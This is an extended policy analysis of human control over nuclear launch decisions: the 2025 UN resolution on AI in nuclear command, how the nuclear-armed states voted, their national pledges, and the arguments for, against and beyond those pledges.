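None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution on nuclear command. According to UN Press, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it in the Assembly, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

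States voted separately only on the paragraphs about technical weaknesses and about returning to the subject, so the record does not show how many of the nine opponents would have rejected the demand for human control by itself. Some supporters also had reservations about the paragraph on technical weaknesses. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph in committee, saying that it confused the risks of all digital systems with those particular to AI and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

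The nuclear resolution got about 50 fewer votes in favor than the general one, mostly because 44 states abstained on it, compared with 5 on the general one. This is striking because governments are often said to find human control over nuclear weapons the easiest limit on military AI to accept. But the nuclear resolution is also more demanding. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the general resolution as a request that states address AI's opportunities and challenges, with a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. The general resolution makes no demand of any particular group of states, while the nuclear one specifies what a handful of governments should publish about their most secret systems.

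### What the nuclear-armed states said about their votes

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States in its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025). The three governments said they could not support the resolution because it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, but they repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions. The Trump administration had therefore accepted the allies' broad wording by October 2025, seven months before its report to the NPT conference.

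Their objection describes the preamble fairly, but it does not explain why they voted against the resolution. Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint and voted in favor. Australia's delegate wanted more about the opportunities of AI, but thought the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control of the decision. Japan, another American ally, also made the complaint and abstained. The three Western nuclear powers must have had another reason as well, or have cared much more about this one.

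Russia gave the fullest explanation, and announced beforehand that it would vote against the resolution. Its delegate said that AI in nuclear command should not be separated from wider strategic stability, and should be discussed mainly by the states with nuclear weapons. He called the resolution premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control. He argued that without shared definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

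The point about definitions is strong. The existing pledges use "control" without defining it, and Switzerland, on the other side of the vote, also complained that the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field. Russia and Mexico differ mainly about the order of work. Russia wants agreed terms before any commitment, while the resolution starts with the demand and asks governments to work out the terms afterwards. Waiting is a problem if nobody is working on the terms. Since 2009 the P5 have sponsored a dialogue among experts and young scholars on reducing nuclear risks, but it did not cover AI as of February 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Arms Control Association found no active talks in July 2026, which suggests that the discussion Russia wanted to come first had hardly begun.

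China's reasons are harder to establish. In a January 2026 commentary published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. But Russia and the three Western nuclear-weapon states gave different reasons, so it is unclear which of them China shares. China's remarks on the draft of Japan's annual disarmament resolution may be a better clue. China objected to uniform standards for nuclear transparency and said that each country should take transparency measures voluntarily, in line with its own conditions. The same objection would apply to a request to publish doctrines on AI in nuclear command.

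India abstained, but its delegate pledged to the committee on 3 November 2025 that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", three months before Foreign Secretary Misri made a similar statement in Geneva. The delegate also said that AI in NC3 was a complex subject with no common understanding of its main concepts, that AI could improve NC3, and that governments should not stigmatize a whole technology. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders control the weapons so closely. But they urge India to upgrade its NC3 and avoid "doctrinal rigidity" while its rivals adopt AI, which gives India a practical reason to avoid new commitments.

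Pakistan's abstention looks odd because it had urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. According to RSIS's summary, Pakistan objected partly because the resolution was too narrow and left out AI dangers outside NC3. Pakistan also thought the resolution ignored how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run their NC3 and what they disclose. These objections would require different changes, since the first would make the resolution broader and the second would make it less uniform.

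Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea. On 30 October, while speaking about other drafts, the North Korean delegate told the committee that no resolution should put the country's nuclear status up for discussion. Israel spoke on several nuclear texts but not on this one.

### Why a state might keep the pledge and reject the resolution

Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, suggest that the opponents wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. Patil and Rawat, writing for ORF, similarly say the major nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid future commitments that could limit their strategy. No government gave this as its reason, but it explains the pattern better than the complaint about AI's benefits does. A state that makes its own pledge keeps the right to interpret it, whereas the resolution would have given more than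 a hundred other governments a text to cite against that state.

Scope matters most for China, because if it accepted human control over NC3 "systems" as well as over the decision, other states could ask about the software that processes its radar data. Scope is less of a concern for France, the United Kingdom and the United States, because their own wording already covers more than the decision, though it is limited to "critical" actions, a qualifier the resolution does not contain.

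The request for published policies should not have troubled the three Western nuclear powers much either. Britain and the United States had published policies affirming human control in 2022, so they could claim to have done part of what the second paragraph asks. "Operationalizing" the principle in public and reporting on it to an international forum, even voluntarily, would go further than publishing a policy.

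Disarmament politics also influenced the vote. Three of the four operative paragraphs refer to the period "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which makes human control an interim measure. Several supporters read it that way. Zimbabwe warned that reducing nuclear risks was no substitute for disarmament, and Iran welcomed the text as a way to make nuclear-weapon states more accountable. The Western three voted against several other disarmament resolutions in the same session, so some of their opposition was probably habit, and the same demand from a different sponsor might have won more support.

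The American vote also reflected wider opposition to UN work on military AI. The United States supported a general resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against its successor in 2025. Klare quotes its delegation as warning of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States also asked sponsors to stop bringing the same contested nuclear texts to a vote every year, while Mexico's resolution added a new subject to the next year's agenda. France and Britain did not vote against the general resolution, so such opposition cannot explain their votes on Mexico's resolution.

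### The review conference and the next Assembly session

The NPT Review Conference in spring 2026 was an obvious place to start developing the "common understandings" that the Assembly had asked for, but it ended without consensus, so its members adopted no common position on AI.

An agreement there would have left out some nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and Pakistan told the First Committee in 2025 that no conclusion of an NPT conference binds it. Both countries prefer the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where they have seats. But that body works by consensus, and Mexico complained in the same debate that the Conference still could not begin negotiating new agreements.

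The Assembly was due to follow up in autumn 2026, when AI in nuclear command returned to the First Committee's agenda. India's Manish Tewari spoke about it there in October. The agenda item did not require anyone to propose a new text, and it is unclear whether any government put one to a vote. The committee did pass Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Jiji's article mentions the failure of the review conference but not AI. The full Assembly was due to vote on Japan's resolution in early December, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026).

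## The case for the pledge, and why so many states could accept it

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for Mexico's resolution, yet seven of them have promised human control in their own words. Supporters of the launch pledge think these promises are worth having, although the promises are short, vague and easy to withdraw. Some supporters helped write the American version.

One of them, Chris McGuire, argues in the ChinaTalk conversation that removing people from the decision would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, he says, and a leader who does so may set off events that nobody wants. Pranay Vaddi's argument depends less on how reliable machines are. He considers nuclear use a political decision, in which a president has to judge whether the other country's people will fight on and how the choice will be seen abroad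 and at home. If it were only a matter of calculation, he says, the United States could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, worry more about gradual change, warning that without formal agreements, "creeping automation" could make nuclear forces less stable. Their example of what automation might lose is a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when a warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault because there were so few missiles and the radars had not picked them up. He correctly reported a malfunction. But this story supports a broad pledge better than a narrow one, because Petrov was judging sensor data, and a state could replace him with software and still comply with the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on.

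Supporters also value the pledge as a text that rivals can build on. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the Biden-Xi sentence may sound like low-hanging fruit. As Biden's national security adviser, he had called human control "a good place to start", according to ARPU's *AI Out of Nuclear Launch Decisions, Say US and China*. A paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a network that favors a restrained US foreign policy, describes it as a "modest but significant entry point" to wider arms control talks. In January 2024, Depp and Scharre hoped the allied commitment would expand to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, they saw "modest progress" and called the US-Chinese sentence "a valuable first step". Their hope has partly come true, since China and Russia have each made a statement,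 but the five have not made one together.

A published promise also makes a later change of policy easier to see. Senior American officers had spoken in favor of human control before 2022, but Depp and Scharre think official policy sends a stronger signal inside and outside the military. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, want several nuclear-armed states to sign a ban on automated launch. They admit that checking compliance might be impossible, but expect that a state would face more serious consequences for breaking a formal public commitment.

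There is a little evidence for this in the United States. During the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, Vaddi says, a spokesperson stated that the human-in-the-loop position had not changed. When the Trump administration dropped the word "critical" from the American formula in May 2026, anyone could compare the new sentence with the old one. But such a comparison reveals only changes in wording, so outsiders could not use it to detect a change in a government's software if the sentence stayed the same.

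Depp and Scharre argue that a law requiring a human decision for nuclear use would stop a future administration from abandoning the policy without Congress. They cite as precedent a 1980s statute on missile defense that required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Section 1638, which Congress passed later in the year they wrote, is a much softer version of this idea.

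Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, is the most reserved of these supporters. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) calls the emerging consensus on human control "the best we have", but describes the principle as necessary but "clearly insufficient". He thinks national policies are too easy to change and would prefer a binding agreement.

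### How wide the agreement is

Shanahan's article and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) both use the phrase "growing international consensus." Whether human control over nuclear launches is the most widely endorsed limit on AI, as the phrase might suggest, depends on what one counts.

The number of nuclear-armed states that have made the pledge is the most impressive count, because only they could break it. Participants in a June 2025 workshop on AI and nuclear command counted four of the five major nuclear-weapon states, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2025). A year later, the Arms Control Association counted all five, plus India and Pakistan. Some of this growth is real, since India's pledge and Russia's explicitly nuclear statement both came after the workshop. But the later count is also generous, because it includes Pakistan,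 which mainly urged other states to endorse the principle.

The number of endorsers is weaker evidence for the norm, because most of the roughly 60 governments that accepted the nuclear sentence at the Seoul summit have no nuclear weapons and so promised nothing about their own conduct. A similar number endorsed the Political Declaration, but its final version has no nuclear clause, so those endorsements should not count.

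Other international norms for AI have wider support among governments than the nuclear limit. In the General Assembly, far fewer states supported the resolution on nuclear command than the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general. Outside the military field, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Supporters of the nuclear limit can fairly say, though, that most of the states with nuclear weapons have accepted it in some form, including rivals that agree on little else in arms control.

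The governments in these counts did not necessarily promise the same thing, and paraphrases can hide the differences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) says that four nuclear powers, including China, will not integrate AI into "key decision-making" about nuclear weapons. The sentence China agreed to with Biden does not go that far, because it would allow AI to advise the leader who decides. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds "limited clarity on national positions" and on terms such as human control.

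### Why governments could say yes

The pledge protects leaders' own power, which gives them an obvious reason to accept it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) relies heavily on this explanation, arguing that politicians who would not let a machine pick a Supreme Court nominee will not let one start a nuclear war. Biden and Xi therefore found it easy to renounce something they would never have considered. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 published AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. None involved using AI for nuclear decisions, though a secret project might not appear among them.

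The diplomacy was difficult. A November 2024 report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes months of American pressure to overcome a "longstanding resistance" in Beijing. A leader who has no intention of giving a launch decision to a machine may still see no reason to promise a rival that they won't.

Leaders who want to keep the launch decision for themselves may still be happy to automate how it is carried out. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out that autocrats often distrust their own armed forces. Algorithms could reduce the number of people able to disobey a launch order. McGuire likewise explains Perimeter as the product of a leadership that did not trust its people to fire. Leaders will share even the decision if they fear that an attack could kill them or cut them off, as American presidents did by relying on pre-delegation for part of the Cold War. The wish to keep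 power therefore explains a promise to leave the decision to the leader better than a promise to have people carry it out.

The pledge also required no change in practice from most of these governments. France, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced their 2022 formula with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", according to Kimball's notes. Sullivan said in 2024 that neither the United States nor China had been about to hand launch decisions to AI. Russia's 2026 report, in an unofficial translation, describes its approach as "an immutable constant" despite technological progress. Governments have good reason to present a new promise as existing practice, so these statements are weak evidence of how their forces work.

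Russia is the hardest case for this explanation. Depp and Scharre cite Perimeter and Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia is developing, as signs of Russian willingness to accept risks the United States would not. But most accounts of Perimeter have a duty officer at the end of the process, so Russia can argue that its practice matches its words. The UN vote fits the explanation well, because Mexico's resolution asked nuclear-weapon states to do something new.

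Fear of catastrophe presumably also played a part. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, attributes the pledges to concern that an AI warning system could falsely report an attack. Vaddi recalls that the Biden administration put its pledge in a paragraph about unintended nuclear escalation. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), one expert says that nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree".

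Most of the pledges do not cover warning software, which suggests that false alarms were not the main concern. McGuire remembers that few people in policy circles took the risk seriously in 2021, when he proposed the American sentence. The scale of the harm is also not enough by itself to make governments agree. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026 although everyone understood what those arsenals could do. Fear was probably a stronger motive for the states without nuclear weapons, which would suffer from a launch they had no part in deciding.

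The military case for giving up human control is weak, at least for a well-protected nuclear power. McGuire describes the downside of leaving the decision to the president as "a very stressful few minutes", and says the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. AI Frontiers adds that armed forces want AI mostly for fast conventional fighting. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Nuclear planners gain less from speed because their targets are usually large and chosen in advance.

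Kimball notes that the major military powers have, by contrast, generally resisted binding rules on conventional autonomous weapons. McGuire recalls that he and his colleagues looked for decisions besides nuclear launch to reserve for humans and found no clear line, because automation promised such large advantages that Defense Department officials were uneasy about drawing one.

Schwartz and Horowitz have evidence that automating nuclear launches could help a country make threats. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. That prospect would not deter a machine programmed to fire. The researchers surveyed more than 100 members of the British Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear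 weapon if NATO intervened. They randomly assigned some respondents to read that an automated system would carry out the threat and others to read that humans would.

Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of Parliament were 9 points more likely to favor backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable. The effect is modest, and respondents were told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies of this. Even so, the result suggests that some states would give up more by making the pledge than McGuire's argument implies.

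Horowitz expects automation to tempt states that doubt their nuclear forces could survive a first strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from North Korea, which fits his argument. Pakistan fits less well because it has endorsed human control, though mostly as a principle for others. With only nine nuclear-armed states, this pattern is weak evidence.

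The pledges were also easier to accept because none of them gives anyone a right to inspect. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret", and Schwartz and Horowitz think governments would refuse to share the source code of a launch system in case an enemy found a weakness. Hardly any nuclear-armed state would have accepted the pledge if it had required such access. But the lack of inspection cannot explain the agreement by itself, because the United States voted in 2025 against the UN's general resolution on military AI, which did not provide for inspections either.

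The best-supported explanation is that each government could choose wording it found acceptable. Several governments responded differently to different texts. China did not endorse the broad Seoul text but accepted the narrow sentence with Biden. India promised that humans would decide on nuclear use but abstained on Mexico's resolution. Russia rejected the term "meaningful human control" but later reported that humans play a "decisive role". These texts also had different sponsors and settings, but the pattern recurs often enough to suggest that the wording mattered a great deal.

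Even the fairly broad American sentence leaves much open. It does not settle Depp and Scharre's question of whether an official could simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or whether someone would first have to understand the data and make a judgment. Some governments may prefer this ambiguity. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, the analyst Brideau suggests that Russia might welcome it even if it has no plans to use AI in launches, because it could then add the subject to the wider list of issues it wants to negotiate with the United States. That would be consistent with Russia's 2025 objection at the UN to separating AI from the rest of strategic stability.

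### The Reagan-Gorbachev sentence of 1985

The most encouraging precedent for a short, non-binding sentence is the statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Reagan first used these words publicly in April 1982, when his administration was worried about a growing antinuclear movement. He and Gorbachev included them in a joint statement in Geneva in November 1985, at the first summit between their countries in more than six years. In The Foreign Service Journal (2016), a member of Reagan's administration calls the joint statement "a big statement" and the start of the nuclear arms reductions that followed. GZERO Media reports that Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said in one speech both that a nuclear war must never be fought and that weapon systems should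 remain under human control.

But a great deal of other diplomacy supported the 1985 sentence. Reagan's administration had already reorganized the negotiations on strategic and intermediate-range weapons and appointed new negotiators (The Foreign Service Journal, 2021). In Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev also agreed in principle to halve strategic arms and to seek an interim deal on intermediate-range forces. The National Security Archive considers the summit important mainly because each side learned about the other. The two leaders met again in Reykjavik in October 1986 and signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. It is hard to tell how much of this the sentence caused, since the talks that led to the cuts were under way before the leaders agreed on it.

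The Biden-Xi sentence had much less to support it. The two presidents agreed on it at what observers expected to be their last meeting. No negotiation that could add detail to it was under way then or in July 2026.

The later history of the 1985 statement is also less encouraging. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021, and the leaders of all five recognized nuclear-weapon states did so in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, has made nuclear threats against both Ukraine and NATO. The comparison therefore supports a modest hope for the AI pledge. Such a statement can last for decades, and later leaders can readily reaffirm it, but the 1985 statement did not stop one of them from threatening nuclear use. The AI pledge is more specific in that it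 concerns how a government makes a decision, so a state that handed its launch decision to a machine would break it even in peacetime.

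## The case that the pledge asks too little

Most critics of the launch pledge agree that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they think the pledge asks too little given the danger. They include the governments behind the UN resolution on nuclear command, disarmament groups, an assembly of Nobel laureates, and analysts who think people are worrying about the wrong risk. Some of their arguments show only that the pledge is insufficient, so governments should keep it and do more. Critics who call the pledge harmful have to show that the world would be better off without it.

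### The laureates and the disarmament states

From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' traditional summer residence near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, was one of the two groups that initiated the meeting, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 laureates and laureate organizations among the participants. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part.

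The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), includes the pledge that an automated system should never make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon", but it also asks for much more. It calls for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls on nuclear-armed states to review how vulnerable their forces are to manipulation by AI, lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, move away from launch on warning, and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

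The declaration does not bind any government. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, calls it "a useful starting point" whose value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules. That would be difficult because the declaration does not define "reckless," and no government would describe its own software that way. A treaty in these terms would need the kind of definitions that the launch pledges also lack.

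The states that sponsored the UN resolution also start from the goal of disarmament. Mexico submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and in presenting it told the First Committee that total elimination was the only guarantee against the risk of nuclear weapons, according to the UN Transcripts record. Kazakhstan and Kiribati also lead the General Assembly's work on help for countries harmed by nuclear use and testing. Egypt, another supporter, sees risks from AI in the "entire lifecycle" of nuclear weapons, and a promise about the launch decision would not cover most of that lifecycle.

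Kimball notes that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has recommended legally binding rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The UN's position on nuclear command may be stricter than any of the pledges. Deen reports in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* that the United Nations considers putting AI into nuclear command systems an unacceptable risk, whereas the pledges allow it. But Deen attributes this view to the organization as a whole and quotes no official, so it is uncertain whether Guterres would take the same position.

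### A promise to keep doing the same thing

The simplest objection is that the pledge restates what states already do. AI Frontiers makes this point about the Biden-Xi sentence, and several nuclear-armed states partly confirm it by describing human control as their existing practice. A promise that changes nobody's behavior seems unlikely to reduce the risk of war.

AI Frontiers adds that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts people from three more likely dangers. The first is an AI arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against America's 3,700, but leaders may not tolerate a similar gap in AI because they believe that whoever leads will win everything. The second is misjudgment. Faked images have already misled heads of state, and a rival's AI is much harder to assess than its ships or missiles. The third is speed. New glide weapons can maneuver around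 sensors and leave a government less than ten minutes to respond, compared with roughly 15 to 30 before. A nuclear war could begin in any of these ways without breaking any launch pledge, because a person would have decided to launch.

The best reply to the objection that the pledge only restates current practice is that a promise to maintain a practice matters more when conditions are changing. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission. His statement suggests that officers will rely on such software more and more, though it does not show that AI is in the launch chain, since the command also does other work. Governments are easier to persuade to rule something out before they are tempted to do it.

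AI Frontiers also weakens its own case by listing section 1638 and the Biden-Xi sentence among its reasons to expect that machines will not get the launch decision. If the two measures help to prevent that, they are worth something. The commentary acknowledges that governments could change or ignore such rules, and it relies mainly on leaders' unwillingness to share power. But the history of pre-delegation makes that unwillingness a weak guarantee.

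So the restatement objection shows at most that the pledge is insufficient. The distraction argument would show harm if the pledge had taken attention away from something better, but there is little evidence that it did. The AI Frontiers commentary cites millions of dollars in research grants from funders that include the US Department of Defense and Anthropic. Yet much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons, including Saltini's and Shanahan's, is about bad information reaching human leaders, which the commentary itself lists among the likelier dangers. American officials did spend a couple of years getting one sentence from China, but it is hard to name a more useful agreement that China would have accepted in that time.

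### Humans can also start a nuclear war

Kimball told the laureates that the world is already vulnerable to "potentially irrational behavior from the handful of humans" who can order a nuclear strike. The pledge does not reduce their power. An American president who keeps every promise about AI can still order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent, even in response to a warning that turns out to be false.

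This objection also casts doubt on the value of human control. A president who has less than ten minutes to decide is formally in control but has little chance to question what he is told. Kimball therefore wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The laureates make similar demands about alert levels and want leaders to have more time to decide. Oddly, their declaration does not mention sole authority, and they do not ask for a second person to have a say.

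In India's October 2026 statement, Manish Tewari said that humans should decide on nuclear use and that India was prepared to turn its policy of no first use into a multilateral legal arrangement, according to News India Times. Since 1998 India has sponsored a UN resolution that draws attention to weapons on hair-trigger alert, and it argues for de-alerting, or making weapons less ready for immediate launch.

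Defenders of the pledge reply that a reckless leader and a faulty machine are separate risks, and that reducing one does not usually make the other worse. Most pledges do not specify which human must be in control, or how many, so a state could require a second official's consent or take its missiles off alert without breaking its promise. Even section 1638, which assumes that the President decides, would not stop Congress from passing another law to limit his authority.

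Changes in nuclear posture are also much harder to get than the AI pledge. In their joint statement explaining their votes against Mexico's resolution, France, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected another resolution's description of extended deterrence as "hastening nuclear decision-making". Extended deterrence is the promise to protect allies with one's own nuclear weapons. These governments would not accept even a critical phrase about their posture, so critics who refused the pledge until the posture changed would probably get neither the pledge nor the change.

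The posture objection therefore shows that the pledge is insufficient, though in one case the pledge might also help preserve the problem. A government could install software to help its leader decide within a few minutes, cite the pledge as proof that a human is still in control, and then see less reason to adopt a slower posture. A pledge that covered advice and warning as well as the final order would make this harder.

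### Promises that a government can drop

In 2025, India's delegate criticized the moratoria that several states have declared on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in weapons. The delegate called them "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable" and said India would prefer a treaty, according to the UN Transcripts record. The same description applies to the pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, including India's own.

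Kimball also prefers a binding agreement. A September 2026 editorial by Kimball for the Arms Control Association also proposes regular reports by nuclear-armed states on their use of AI in nuclear operations, as well as independent audits.

Governments do drop positions quickly. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists several American reversals in a single UN session. The United States voted against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space that the First Committee had adopted without a vote since 2020, and cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests. During the session, President Trump also ordered nuclear testing to resume, although Bjertén and Varella note that his announcement contained factual errors.

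But a treaty is not permanent either. The same editorial reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have begun to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty. Ukraine has "suspended" its obligations, which the treaty does not allow. A binding agreement mainly adds a procedure for leaving. A government could abandon its launch pledge overnight without telling anyone, whereas a state that withdraws from the Mine Ban Treaty has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons, which gives other governments time to object.

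The American record on the pledge itself is better than this would suggest. The administration that reversed so many other positions has kept the commitment to human control almost unchanged, perhaps because keeping it requires no sacrifice, as the restatement objection implies. The two objections are in some tension, since a government has little reason to withdraw a promise that only describes what it wants to do anyway. But both can hold if the pledge is easy to keep now and becomes a burden later, when automation looks more useful. A treaty would be most valuable then but is probably easier to negotiate beforehand.

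The pledge's non-binding status would be harmful only if governments had accepted it in place of an achievable treaty. No such treaty was achievable, since none of the nine nuclear-armed states would vote even for Mexico's non-binding resolution. According to Deen, SIPRI researcher Vladislav Chernavskikh treats formal recognition of human control as a possible first step, provided the nuclear-weapon states also work out what it means. On that view, the pledge is a weak form of a useful commitment.

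### Whether the pledge makes nuclear weapons look acceptable

Some supporters of disarmament object on moral grounds to talk of managing nuclear weapons responsibly. A government that promises to handle its weapons with care implies that there is an acceptable way to keep them. The more careful it looks, the less pressure it may feel to give them up. If this is right, the pledge does harm even when every government honors it.

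The language of the nuclear-armed states gives this objection some support. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their 2022 commitment in a paper on "responsible practices" for nuclear-weapon states. India called itself "a responsible nuclear weapons state" in the 2025 UN debate. Equatorial Guinea's delegate, responding to this way of thinking but not to India in particular, said there are no "responsible or acceptable nuclear weapons". New Zealand objected to the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" in Japan's disarmament resolution because it implied that nuclear rhetoric could be responsible. Neither country was talking about AI, but by the same reasoning, a promise that no machine will launch a nuclear weapon can suggest that a launch by a human would be acceptable.

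Governments could also use talks about AI to delay disarmament. Egypt raised a similar concern about work on verifying disarmament, warning that it could become "an additional pretext to delay implementation" of the nuclear-weapon states' obligations. Kimball's account of the 2026 NPT Review Conference shows why disarmament states are suspicious. He says the five recognized nuclear-weapon states got every passage that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament" removed from the draft outcome. Three of the five had described their commitment to human control in their reports to the same conference.

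This does not show that the pledge weakened the demand for disarmament. The conference failed to reach consensus for the third time in a row, and the first failure, in 2015, came seven years before the first launch pledge. The United States delegate told the First Committee that the obstacle was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the refusal of China and Russia to engage in arms control. That account is self-serving, but such disputes do seem a more likely cause of the lack of progress than the pledge.

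The best reply comes from the disarmament states, who wrote in the resolution's first paragraph that the elimination of nuclear weapons is "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. Mexico, New Zealand and Zimbabwe all voted for the resolution while continuing to press for abolition. Campaigners have also come to treat AI as another argument for disarmament. Bjertén and Varella, whose organization campaigns for abolition, welcome the resolution as "an important step", and Peace and Health Blog presents the laureates' appeal first of all as a call to abolish nuclear weapons.

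This reply works better for the resolution than for the national pledges, most of which contain no such safeguard. Neither the Biden-Xi sentence nor section 1638 mentions disarmament. The reports to the NPT conference are the most awkward case, because they are meant to show how each state carries out a treaty that obliges it to pursue disarmament negotiations. A government that includes human control in its report can present a promise about who launches its weapons as progress under that treaty. The states that want abolition have so far not accepted such a promise as a substitute for disarmament, so the harm is still only a possibility. They could reduce the risk by asking for any future joint pledge to include the resolution's opening words.

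## The case for using AI in nuclear command under human control

The last two heads of US Strategic Command want AI in much of the work around a nuclear launch decision, but they accept that a person must make it. Critics of the launch pledge want governments to promise more than human control of the final order. In an October 2024 speech that Saalman quotes, General Anthony Cotton said AI would improve decision-making, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, also says AI will not replace humans in key decisions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*.

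Supporters of using AI in nuclear command argue that a president with poor information, a damaged network or only one prepared plan has little real control. They say AI that fixed these problems would strengthen human control, while a ban on AI in NC3 would leave the president with the same few minutes to decide and worse information. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, goes further. If models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, he considers it "irresponsible not to use them". Most supporters reject fully automatic retaliation.

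Herbert Lin describes many of the possible benefits, although he thinks the existing pledges do not go far enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he points out that machine learning is another way of programming computers, which nuclear forces use everywhere. Their staff almost certainly write reports with software that suggests the next word, and nobody objects. He considers it absurd to let AI order a launch, but most serious proposals fall between these two uses, so he wants governments to judge each one separately.

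### How AI is supposed to help

Much of the case for using AI is that it could give the president more time to decide. A missile's flight time is fixed, so every minute that staff spend comparing sensor reports leaves the president one minute less. Even a small saving could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that ten minutes remain when the first reports arrive, and staff need four minutes to combine and check the data. Software that did this work in one minute would give the president nine minutes instead of six.

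Correll says AI can also flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, which gives intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. If a model detected unusual activity at a missile base several days before a launch, leaders would gain days rather than minutes, and analysts could check the finding against other sources.

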